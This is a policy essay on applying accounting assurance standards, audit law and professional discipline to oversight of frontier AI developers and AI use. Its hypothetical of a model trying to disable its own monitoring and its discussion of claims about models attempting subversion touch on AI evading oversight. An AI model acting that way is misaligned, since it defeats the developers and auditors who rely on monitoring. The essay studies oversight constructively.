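Accountants can check a single AI output, such as a summary, for errors, but a bank buying a credit model may want an outside opinion on the model itself, and a government may want one on the company that built it. Accountants already have a general standard for giving such opinions, and from 2028 an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to commission an annual audit. Among outsiders, specialist evaluators have so far examined these developers most closely, and they work under different terms from auditors.

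### How ISAE 3000 works

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* is the IAASB's standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. When consulting on the standard, the IAASB called it principles-based and suitable for a broad range of subjects. A practitioner can therefore use it for a factory's accident record or a hiring algorithm.

Every engagement involves at least three parties. The responsible party, such as the developer of a hiring tool, answers for what is being examined. The practitioner examines it and writes a report, and the intended users, such as employers thinking of buying the tool, rely on that report. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, adds the roles of commissioning the work and measuring the system, which may belong to somebody else. For example, a laboratory could measure how often the tool rejects women, and the practitioner could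 then give assurance on the laboratory's result.

The practitioner also needs suitable criteria, meaning ones that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The claim that the tool is fair is too vague to test unless the criteria define fairness, for example as selecting equally qualified men and women at rates no more than five percentage points apart. If the tool selects 300 of 1,000 qualified men and 240 of 1,000 qualified women, the gap is six points and it fails. If the developer proposed a ten-point limit because it already knew about the gap, the practitioner should question whether the criterion is neutral.

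After gathering evidence, the practitioner gives a written conclusion. In a reasonable assurance engagement, this is a positive opinion, for instance that the tool met the criterion. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner reports only that they found nothing to suggest the tool failed to meet it.

### Did the developer follow its own safety framework?

In a safety framework, an AI developer explains how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what precautions it will take. In an invented example, a developer releases six models in 2028 and then asks a practitioner for reasonable assurance that it followed its framework, which contains five commitments.

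| Commitment | Possible evidence | Can the practitioner reach a conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Run a listed set of tests before each release | Test logs; a rerun of some tests | Yes |
| Have the safety committee approve each release in advance | Dated minutes; interviews with members | Yes |
| Have a person review every alert about a model's behaviour inside the company | The alert log; a sample of reviews | Yes |
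| Retest a model once it is "significantly more capable" | Benchmark scores | Only if the developer has defined "significantly" |
| Release only safe models | The developer's own safety argument | Not without agreed criteria for "safe" |

The practitioner has to start by checking that there were only six models, because the safety team can't have tested a model that nobody told it about. She can compare the developer's list with the models available to customers and with records of the company's largest computing jobs.

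Then she compares the approval and release dates. The committee approved five models before release and the sixth two days afterwards. She has to judge whether this lapse is material to the people who rely on her report. It may be, even though the delay was only two days, because the committee can't prevent a release that has already happened.

One of the approvals given on time could hide a worse problem. Suppose the developer ran all its tests on a version of the model saved on 10 February and the committee approved that version on the 20th, but engineers kept training the model until the 28th and released the result. Every document is genuine, but nobody tested the model that customers received. The practitioner will notice only if she compares the identifiers of the tested and released versions.

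Software can confirm that each of the 12,000 alerts has a recorded decision, but somebody has to read an alert to judge whether the reviewer took it seriously. If the practitioner reads 60 at random and finds no careless reviews, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the reviews were careless. Nearly 600 could still be careless, and one of them might concern a model that tried to disable its own monitoring. So she should read all the alerts that look severe and sample the rest.

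She could conclude that, except for the late approval, the developer complied in all material respects with the first three commitments. She should leave the other two out of her opinion and say so prominently. Otherwise many readers will take "complied with its safety framework" to mean that the models are safe.

The developer also wrote the safety framework, so it could earn a clean report every year by promising very little. The requirement for complete and neutral criteria gives some protection, because a practitioner should refuse criteria that leave out something users need to know. But refusing takes some courage, because the developer is paying the practitioner.

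### Where the criteria run out

Unclear thresholds have already caused disagreement at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined what the company had published about the risk of AI automating AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

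Better definitions would not remove all the doubt, because the measurements are imprecise. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. If a framework required extra precautions once the rate of progress had doubled, a practitioner could not tell from these figures whether the developer had broken it. A framework that required the precautions as soon as the upper end of the interval reached two would be much easier to audit.

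European auditors faced a similar gap under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend content. Brown reports that the European Commission based its audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. The big accounting firms handled procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. But they largely lacked criteria for how the algorithms behaved, so each firm had to develop some of its own.

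Brown works for BABL AI, an AI audit firm that lobbied the Commission to take this approach, so he has an interest in calling it a success. But he acknowledges that practitioners have no settled way to decide how many answers are enough to sample when a model may answer the same question differently each time. He also notes that firms that understand assurance often lack the technical skill to test models, while many technical specialists have no training in assurance.

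Some companies point instead to certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI risks within an organisation. A certificate shows that a company has suitable policies and processes, but not how any particular model performs, so a certified company could still sell a biased hiring tool.

### What the standard setters have begun

The IAASB does not appear to have started work on a standard for AI assurance. It uses its *Technology Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions*, which it updates at least twice a year, to help decide what to work on next. In the meantime, ISAE 3000 applies by default. American practitioners can use the AICPA's attestation standards, which Brown considers equivalent in substance. So far, ICAEW has mainly contributed a warning that AI assurance may be hard to obtain.

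One open question for IESBA in Peres Jorge's May talk was how to map the commercial ties between accounting firms and technology providers. These ties are especially awkward when the firm is examining the provider itself. A firm that uses a developer's model in its own audits, and also earns fees by installing that model for clients, has a lot to lose from a damaging report on the developer.

A dedicated AI assurance standard could take years. The IAASB approved its project on sustainability assurance in September 2022 and published the standard, ISSA 5000, in November 2024. According to the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance ISSA 5000*, it takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, though practitioners may apply it earlier. For most companies, that means information about 2027, which they will publish in 2028. If the IAASB began an AI standard in January 2027 and worked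 at the same pace, it would publish it in early 2029 and bring it into force in 2031.

AI might well take longer. Companies had been publishing carbon figures under established reporting frameworks for years before ISSA 5000, and practitioners already had a separate standard for assuring those figures. Developers have no comparable framework for reporting on a model's safety.

ISSA 5000 allows practitioners who are not accountants to provide assurance, provided they follow the IESBA Code and ISQM 1 or rules at least as demanding. A similar standard for AI would let specialist evaluators sign assurance reports if they accepted independence and quality rules as strict as those for accounting firms.

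### The Illinois audit requirement

In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires some AI developers to commission an independent audit every year. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar laws but do not require independent audits.

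The engrossed bill, the text as it left its first chamber, gives the fullest account of the duty, and law firms' summaries of the enacted law agree with it on the main points. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. The auditor doesn't have to be an accountant, hold a licence or register with anyone. An accounting firm that hires specialists could qualify, and so could a small evaluator that has never signed an assurance report.

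The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law contains this phrase, which the bill does not define. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to the rules for auditing financial statements, which do not cover whether a developer tested its model for knowledge of bioweapons. An accountant would probably turn to the AICPA's attestation standards, while an evaluator might argue that its own methods are best practice. Two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have followed the law.

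Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* seems to overstate what the audits cover when it describes them as examining "model risks and mitigations". The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The main duties are to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the auditor faces much the same question as the practitioner in the invented example. The state can also fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

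The Illinois text bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. Accountants' independence rules also cover family ties, job negotiations and reviews of the firm's own work. The Illinois text does not clearly prevent a consultancy from helping a developer write its framework and later auditing it.

Auditors get access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid them to copy it, remove it or take notes. These limits make sense for information that could help someone steal a model, but they also make it difficult for auditors to show afterwards what evidence they based their conclusions on.

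Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties against the developer, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill sets no penalty for a careless auditor. An accountant would still answer to a professional body, but an evaluator that belongs to none would mainly risk its reputation.

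Other states may follow. Virginia's legislature ordered a study, due by 1 November 2026, of whether independent organisations could verify AI systems, and Brown mentions similar proposals elsewhere.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers began letting evaluators in before any law required it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail.

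| | Financial auditor | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Fee from the company | None, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access | Whatever the audit needs | "Employee-like" | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Company's power over the report | None over the opinion | No veto, but can require redactions | Can request redactions; bars results on internal-only models |

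The evaluators compare well with auditors on payment, because the companies they examine pay them no fee, but their position is less secure. A company that dismisses its auditor has to find another, whereas a developer that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluator back. METR has some protection because it works with several developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

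Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot block METR's reports. Anthropic can still redact them heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

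Readers of a company's accounts don't see the auditor's evidence either, only the opinion. But a regulator can inspect the audit firm's working papers to check whether the evidence supported that opinion. No regulator inspects METR's work in this way. Under Transluce's arrangement, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, which partly substitutes for such an inspection.

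Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Auditors wouldn't base a conclusion on one conversation either, but their clients can't stop them from using what an employee told them.

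Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access fell well short of the "employee-like" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

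However, ISAE 3000 already covers missing evidence. A practitioner who can't get enough must qualify the conclusion or decline to give one. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may explain publicly how the limits affected its work, which partly serves the same purpose. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, adds that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. For a security hole, that is reasonable if the delay is short.

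**Personal and financial ties.** Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would fail the rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An audit firm would normally have to remove people with close personal ties to a client from that client's audit.

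Gyges makes a good case about the rules, but he goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check. METR published the finding about Anthropic's threshold, which can't have been welcome to Anthropic. Still, outsiders can't know what a less friendly evaluator would have found.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like consultancy than assurance.

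### Proposals for auditing developers

Evaluators have started to write stricter rules for themselves. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. It also rules out evaluators that do other significant business with the developer. A large consultancy such as Accenture, which Anthropic uses as an evaluator, may find that condition hard to meet.

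The letter recommends AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its pilot. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in the standard. Its employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer or have a job offer from it, and it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The job-offer gap is the easiest to fix because accountants already have a rule for it. Auditors who are negotiating a job with a client must tell their firm, which then takes them off the audit.

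Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. This closely resembles an assurance engagement in which the practitioner tests the developer's claim. The four claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI vary a lot in how easy they are to audit. "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" is a claim about past events, so an evaluator can search the logs once everyone agrees what counts as an attempt. The claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers is much harder to audit, because logs don't record incentives.

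Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because developers do not make standardised claims about safety and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She worries that the public will end up relying on opaque judgements, and wants developers and evaluators to share the evidence. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

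Cotra's objection is strong against any opinion that a model is safe, but much weaker against an opinion that the developer tested the version it released, or that a person reviewed every alert. Those are ordinary questions of fact, and evaluators will need reliable answers to them before they can interpret the test results. An assurance practitioner could report on the facts under ISAE 3000, while evaluators such as METR could separately publish their judgement of the risk and state how uncertain it is.

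## How the professions' rules differ and how they have been enforced

The texts that accountants, actuaries and treasurers work under differ considerably in how binding they are and how much they cover. The table compares the main ones. "General duties" means a text covers a subject only through broader rules.

| Text | Binding force | AI as tool or risk | Human review | Reliance on vendors | Agents | Documentation | Disclosure to clients | Sanction |
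|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IESBA Code | Binding once adopted | Mainly a tool | Decide whether output suits its purpose | Weigh what the accountant can find out | General duties | General duties | Limitations of the service | Reprimand to expulsion, through the professional body |
| CCAB draft statement | None beyond the Code | Mainly a tool | Keep a human in the loop | Ask for model cards | Limit autonomy; kill switches | Be open about tools and prompts | State AI use in the engagement letter | Only through the Code |
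| FRC guidance on AI in audits | None | Tool | Lighter if testing is stricter | Test output; may use independent assurance | Checks during the work | Firm's records and audit file | Not covered | Only through existing standards |
| IAASB draft standards | Binding once final and adopted | Both | Evaluate information used as evidence | General duties | General duties | No new rule in ISA 500 | Not covered | Through national regulators and bodies |
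| PCAOB amendments | Binding | Mainly a tool | Investigate items that software picks out | General duties | General duties | General duties | Not covered | Censure and fines |
| TAS 100 (UK actuaries) | Binding | Tool | Understand and test the model | Same duties as for the actuary's own models | General duties | General duties | Bias and limitations | Through the IFoA or FRC |
| ASOPs (US actuaries) | Binding, but actuaries may justify departures | Tool | Check that the model suits its purpose | Seek a basic understanding; disclose reliance | General duties | Clear enough for another actuary to appraise | Reliance on a vendor's model | Through the professional body |
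| IAA papers | None | Tool, rated by risk | Decide where a person reviews results | Validate independently; seek audit rights | Consider how independently the system acts | Data cards, model cards, version logs | Guide for users | None |
| ACT code (treasurers) | Binding on members | Not mentioned | General duties | General duties | General duties | General duties | General duties | Fine of up to £1,000, suspension or expulsion |

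### Differences in detail, vendors and disclosure

The binding texts contain little detail about AI, mainly because standards take a long time to make. The detail is in guidance that professionals are not obliged to follow. For example, an auditor who ignores the FRC's advice on AI agents does not in itself break a rule. The IESBA Code does require accountants to consider whether a tool suits the job before relying on it, but it does not specify how to test the tool.

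The texts also differ on vendors that refuse to explain their models. A British auditor may still be able to use such a model after thorough testing, and an American actuary can disclose that they relied on it, but a British actuary may have to stop using it.

Auditors can make up for a weak tool with other evidence, but an actuary's model often produces the figure that clients use. This may explain why the FRC is stricter with actuaries than with auditors. It doesn't explain the gap between British and American actuaries, which probably has more to do with the greater flexibility of the American standards.

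Disclosure of AI use varies most between kinds of work. Australia's accounting ethics board advises practitioners to declare any use of AI, including the AI methods behind reports on valuation, forensic accounting and corporate finance, according to *Ensuring accountants' compliance with new technology revisions* (Tse, 2025). The audit texts in the table don't address disclosure. One reason may be that readers of a valuation often want to challenge its method, whereas an audit report uses standard wording and shows little of the working behind it.

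All the texts leave responsibility with the human professional. British tax guidance from January 2026, quoted by the accounting firm UHY, tells advisers to have a qualified professional review AI output in the context of the particular client. A UK tax tribunal took the same view of AI in a case described in ICAS's *AI at the tax tribunal*, holding that "the human who relies on its use bears the responsibility for the accuracy".

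### Professional bodies have mostly punished students

Nearly all the published disciplinary cases that mention AI concern students who cheated. ACCA's *Disciplinary Committee ordered student removed* (2025) describes a student in China who took a remote exam in September 2024. The committee upheld a charge that covered copying live questions into ChatGPT or letting somebody else do so. It also found that the student had been dishonest and broken several exam regulations. On 12 August 2025 it removed the student from the register and ordered them to pay £7,951.50 in costs.

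The Taxation Disciplinary Board, which hears complaints against UK tax advisers, dealt with three students who used generative AI in the Association of Taxation Technicians' November 2024 exams. Tax Adviser's February *Disciplinary reports* (2026) records that tribunals found all three dishonest at hearings in June and September 2025. The tribunals recommended removing them from the student register and ordered costs of £2,520 to £4,410.

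A fourth student kept their place but received a two-year censure, which an appeal tribunal upheld on 11 March 2026, according to the May edition of Tax Adviser's *Disciplinary reports* (2026). The tribunal found that the student had lacked integrity and discredited the profession, and ordered them to pay costs of £5,386. The published summary does not mention dishonesty, which may explain the lighter penalty.

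ICAS has applied its code of ethics to a test set by a student's employer rather than by ICAS. In January 2025, the student used Microsoft Copilot to answer 27 questions in the firm's audit training assessment, although the firm had expressly prohibited AI. According to ICAS's *Publicity notices*, the Investigation Committee found a breach of the principle of integrity and reprimanded the student, but imposed no fine or costs because of the student's personal circumstances. The committee accepted that the student had not intended to deceive the firm, but still treated the conduct as cheating.

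ICAEW has also issued a consent order, a sanction that the member accepts without a hearing, to a trainee who presented AI-generated material as their own work in an apprenticeship assessment. Several other orders in the same batch are for poor audit evidence and lack of independence, but ICAEW does not link any of them to AI.

Actuarial bodies may have punished students for using AI without recording it as the offence. The IFoA bans generative AI in its exams, which some Australian actuarial students sit. The Actuaries Institute's *Disciplinary Scheme Notice* of August 2026 reports IFoA findings against 16 such students, five of whom received 24-month bans. The reasons include phones within reach, suspected second devices and typing that produced nothing on the screen. The notice does not mention AI, but a student could easily run a chatbot on a second device, and examiners can penalise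 a student for having a phone without proving what was on it.

There appears to be no published decision in which an accounting or actuarial body penalised a member for using AI badly in client work.

### Penalties from employers and clients

The best-known case against a senior accountant began with an employer, KPMG Australia. In July 2025, a partner who was a registered company auditor took the firm's compulsory course on AI. Staff could download the reference manual and consult it during the test, but the firm forbade them to upload it to an AI tool. The partner uploaded it to help answer a question. KPMG's monitoring systems detected this in August, according to HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*.

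KPMG fined the partner A$10,000 and made them retake the test (The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026)). The firm was enforcing its own policy and took the fine from the partner's future income. The partner reported the matter to Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand, which opened an investigation but does not appear to have published a result by early December 2026.

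The partner's case was one of 28 that KPMG had found since July, and the others involved managers or more junior staff. The known cases are a small share of the more than 20,000 internal tests the firm runs each year, though its systems may have missed some cases.

A regulator can also punish a firm for failing to prevent cheating. In September 2021 the PCAOB censured KPMG Australia and fined it $450,000 because its auditors had cheated on internal tests (Ho, *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors*). The PCAOB treated the cheating as a breach of its quality control standards. In 2022 EY agreed to pay US regulators $100 million after employees cheated on ethics exams and misled investigators (Kingsley Napley, 2026). Both cases came before ChatGPT, but a regulator could apply the same reasoning to a firm whose staff cheat with AI.

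Deloitte Australia paid a penalty to a client, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had hired it in December 2024 to write a report under a contract worth about A$440,000. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, found that the report cited academic papers that did not exist and contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment (Fortune (2025)).

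The department, DEWR, seems to have learned of the problem from a journalist. It forwarded the journalist's enquiry to Deloitte and asked for a response by the end of the day, according to correspondence it released. Deloitte acknowledged using generative AI and corrected the report. It refunded a little over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of the contract's value.

The refund was a commercial settlement, and no professional body appears to have published a sanction over the report. HRD mentions reports that the partner responsible was leaving Deloitte amid disciplinary action, but that would be a penalty from the employer. The Australian corporate regulator would have had difficulty intervening because, as a commissioner acknowledged, its powers over the big firms' non-audit work are limited.

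### A tax tribunal's criticism of an ICAEW firm

A tribunal case comes closest to a finding of bad professional work with AI. In *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), which the First-tier Tribunal decided on 8 January, the taxpayer's representatives were chartered accountants regulated by ICAEW. They had used AI to prepare their skeleton argument, a written outline of the case, and its summaries of earlier judgments were inaccurate, irrelevant or misleading.

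According to Ross Martin, a tax information service, the tribunal found that the accountants had not properly checked the AI's output and that this was professional incompetence for a regulated accountant. HMRC, the UK tax authority, asked the tribunal to strike out the appeal without a full hearing. Paul Robinson Solicitors notes that the tribunal refused, so the advisers' mistakes did not end the taxpayer's case.

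The tribunal's criticism is not a disciplinary penalty. ICAEW would have to bring its own case under its bye-laws, and it does not appear to have published a decision about the firm's use of AI.

Lawyers have faced harsher consequences. In September 2026, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reported that a registered foreign lawyer had lost the right to practise after using misleading AI-generated quotations and citations. He had used them to defend himself before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which was deciding whether to punish him.

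The courts have also made such conduct easier to punish. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the Upper Tribunal noted a considerable rise in fictitious citations in late 2025. Legal representatives who seek judicial review there must now sign a statement that each authority exists, can be found using its citation and supports their argument. Those who sign it and cite false authorities should ordinarily expect to be referred to their regulator.

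### Why so few cases involve client work

The gap exists only partly because the rules on AI are new. ICAS punished its student under the long-standing principle of integrity, and a body could use the duty of competence in the same way against a member who sends out unchecked AI output. Discipline is not always slow either, as ACCA's hearing took place 11 months after the exam.

Audit cases take much longer. On 7 October 2026 the FRC announced sanctions against Deloitte over its audits of the transport company Go-Ahead for the financial years 2016 to 2020, the last of which had ended more than six years earlier (FRC's *Sanctions against Deloitte LLP* (2026)). At that pace, a sanction for a bad audit of the 2026 accounts would arrive in about 2033. No audit regulator appears to have penalised a firm for using AI badly in an audit. So far the FRC has warned firms not to overhype their AI to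 sell clients more services (Hodge's *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (2026)).

It is also possible that accountants rarely misuse AI in client work. Many of their figures have to agree with a bank balance or a ledger, so a colleague may catch an invented number before it leaves the firm. But accountants seem worried about AI. *More Accountants Say AI is Profession's Biggest Ethical Challenge* (Bramwell, 2026) describes an ACCA report that found a dramatic increase in the number who rank AI use as the leading ethical challenge, though this finding doesn't show how often accountants misuse it.

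Weak detection is probably the main reason for the lack of cases outside audit. Exam bodies watch candidates and run their work through software. PQ Magazine's *Cheating on the rise?* reports that ICAEW's education team passes suspected plagiarism, including the use of AI, to its conduct department. KPMG found people breaking its policy as soon as it began monitoring tests for AI in 2024. Judges and opposing lawyers look up citations, and Rudge could check those in Deloitte's report because the government had published it.

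Most accounting and actuarial work has no such audience. If a company's cash forecast is wrong, its directors may blame the economy and never learn that a chatbot supplied a bad assumption. Clients who do discover a mistake may prefer a quick refund to pursuing a complaint.

Professional bodies therefore depend heavily on reports from people inside firms. ICAEW reminds firms that they must report misconduct, but a firm can only report what it has noticed. Clients can also complain, and the IFoA accepts complaints from anyone about a named member. But a client who doesn't know that an actuary used AI has less reason to suspect a problem. Telling clients about AI use, as the CCAB and the Australian ethics board recommend, would make complaints more likely.

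## Whether the professions could help oversee AI

A distributed oversight layer would consist of many professionals who check AI where it affects accounts, insurance and payments. Each would have access to the company's records and a personal duty to check properly, and could lose their licence or membership if they didn't.

If a retailer used an AI agent to order stock and pay suppliers, the finance manager would decide how much the agent could spend without approval, the auditor would test whether its payments were genuine, and the insurer would ask who could switch it off. None of them would need an opinion on whether advanced AI is dangerous in general.

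No professional body appears to have adopted this as policy. But US law has relied on auditors in a similar way since 1933, and legal scholars have studied when such reliance works.

### What makes a gatekeeper effective

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people who neither commit misconduct nor profit much from it, but could prevent it. He focused on those who can stop a wrongdoer by refusing to cooperate, and called their liability "gatekeeper liability". An accountant who won't sign a fraudulent company's accounts is a gatekeeper.

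*Why Do Auditors Fail?* (Coffee, 2019) uses "gatekeeper" more broadly, to mean someone who vouches for a company to investors and stakes a reputation built over decades and many clients. The company has more reason to deceive investors than the gatekeeper does. Investors can believe the gatekeeper because no single client's fee is worth that reputation.

In a hypothetical example, a client brings an audit firm $1 million a year in profit, or $10 million over ten years, and will leave unless the firm approves doubtful accounts. There is a 5% chance that somebody discovers the truth. If discovery would cost the firm $500 million, the expected cost of approving the accounts is $25 million, and the firm should refuse. If discovery would cost only $100 million, the expected cost is $5 million, and the firm can expect to profit by approving them.

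The larger figure is plausible. In 2018 a US trial court ordered PwC to pay $625.3 million for failing to detect a $2.3 billion fraud at Colonial Bank. But penalties have not always been so high. In *Understanding Enron*, Coffee argues that during the 1990s auditors' expected cost of going along with managers fell while the benefits rose, and that companies manipulated and restated their earnings more often as a result.

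A gatekeeper works only if the company needs its cooperation and can't find an easier gatekeeper. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the problem at a reasonable cost, and it must stand to lose more by giving in than by refusing. Coffee adds that outsiders must be able to tell good work from bad, a condition that auditing may not meet. If they can't, a careful firm earns no more than a careless one, and firms compete by cutting costs and pleasing managers.

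### Refusing to sign

A gatekeeper's simplest power is to withhold a signature. If a bank can't show its auditor how an AI model estimated its loan losses, the auditor can qualify the audit opinion or decline to give one, which may alarm the bank's investors and regulators. The threat alone may persuade the bank to fix the model.

If a company's chatbot gives customers dangerous medical advice, the auditor may have no grounds to refuse to sign off on the accounts, because the advice does not affect the accounts until somebody sues.

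Refusing is also usually private. Cunningham (2007), in *Beyond Liability*, contrasts gatekeepers, who generally keep what they learn confidential, with whistleblowers, who tell the authorities or the public. If an auditor resigns quietly over an AI model, the company can keep the model and look for another auditor.

### Reporting illegality

Accountants can sometimes go further under the IESBA Code's rules on non-compliance with laws and regulations (NOCLAR), which took effect on 15 July 2017. According to IESBA's *Post-Implementation Review* (2026), regulators had worried after scandals such as Enron that the duty of confidentiality discouraged accountants from reporting crimes, and that auditors who suspected a crime simply resigned.

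The rules apply to every accountant who follows the Code, including those who work in companies. Auditors and senior managers have heavier duties than junior staff. The rules cover laws that directly affect material figures in the accounts, and other laws that may be fundamental to the business. IESBA's examples include fraud, data protection, and public health and safety.

An auditor who suspects a breach must first understand it and discuss it with the client's managers or board. The auditor then advises them to put it right, and to tell the authorities if the law or the public interest requires it. If their response is inadequate, the auditor must consider further steps, such as going to an authority or withdrawing from the engagement, though withdrawing does not replace the other steps.

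The Code permits accountants to report a breach that could cause substantial harm, but does not require them to. They should consider whether an authority exists that can act, whether the law protects them from retaliation, and whether anyone would be in physical danger. If a harmful breach is imminent, an accountant in business may report it to an authority immediately, according to IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code Installment 8 of 12 NOCLAR for PAIBs*.

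An early outline in IESBA's *Responding to Non-compliance with Laws and Regulations* proposed a stronger rule, which would have required disclosure where it was in the public interest and local law allowed it. The FRC also pressed for more, asking that accountants satisfy themselves, where possible and appropriate, that somebody had told a suitable authority. American auditors of listed companies already have a firmer duty under a separate law. They must report illegal acts to the company first, and then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if the company does not respond satisfactorily.

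NOCLAR's main limit for AI is that it covers only breaches of law. An accountant who handles safety-testing invoices at an AI developer might notice that the company released a model without running a test it had committed to in its safety framework. Illinois's SB 315 requires the developers it covers to follow their frameworks, so this could be a breach of law, and the accountant would have to respond. Where no such law exists, skipping the test might fall outside NOCLAR, however dangerous the model. New AI laws would therefore give accountants more to report, even if the laws didn't mention accountants.

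There is little sign so far that NOCLAR has increased reporting, which was one of its aims. RSM International, an accounting network, told IESBA in its *IESBA Post-Implementation Review (PIR) Survey* (2026) that it had seen no discernible rise in reported cases since 2017, though more of them now concerned cybersecurity. It said staff felt better equipped to raise suspected breaches with clients. It also said that lawyers sometimes withheld evidence because of legal privilege, and that staff in some countries had to weigh their public duty against the safety of whistleblowers. This is one network's account of itself, but RSM supports the rules and had no obvious reason to play down their effect.

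### Speaking up and setting insurance terms

Actuaries have a similar duty. Under the IFoA's code, members should speak up if they have reasonable cause to believe that a course of action is unlawful or unethical. This is broader than NOCLAR, because an actuary could object to a lawful pricing model that treats vulnerable customers badly. But the objection will often go to the employer or client who chose the model. UK pensions law is stricter and requires a scheme's actuary to report a breach to the Pensions Regulator if it is likely to be of material significance to the regulator. This might include a breach in which an AI system underpays thousands of pensioners.

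Insurers can influence companies without accusing them of anything. Suppose a company pays £60,000 a year for cover that includes losses caused by its AI agents, and the insurer offers a 25% discount, worth £15,000, if the company logs every action and has a person approve large payments. If these controls cost £10,000 a year, the company saves £5,000 by adopting them. If they cost £40,000, the discount is too small, and the insurer would have to make the controls a condition of cover.

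Insurers don't yet have enough claims data to know which controls deserve a discount. They also care mainly about losses they would have to pay for, so they have little reason to object if an AI system harms people who have no legal claim against the insured company.

### The case for using the professions

The best argument for gatekeepers is that they can act before damage occurs. Cunningham quotes the legal scholar Ronald Gilson, who called a well-functioning system elegant because "wrongdoing is prevented, rather than punished after the fact". A regulator might not learn that an AI agent has been paying false invoices until the company collapses, whereas the auditor looks at those payments every year.

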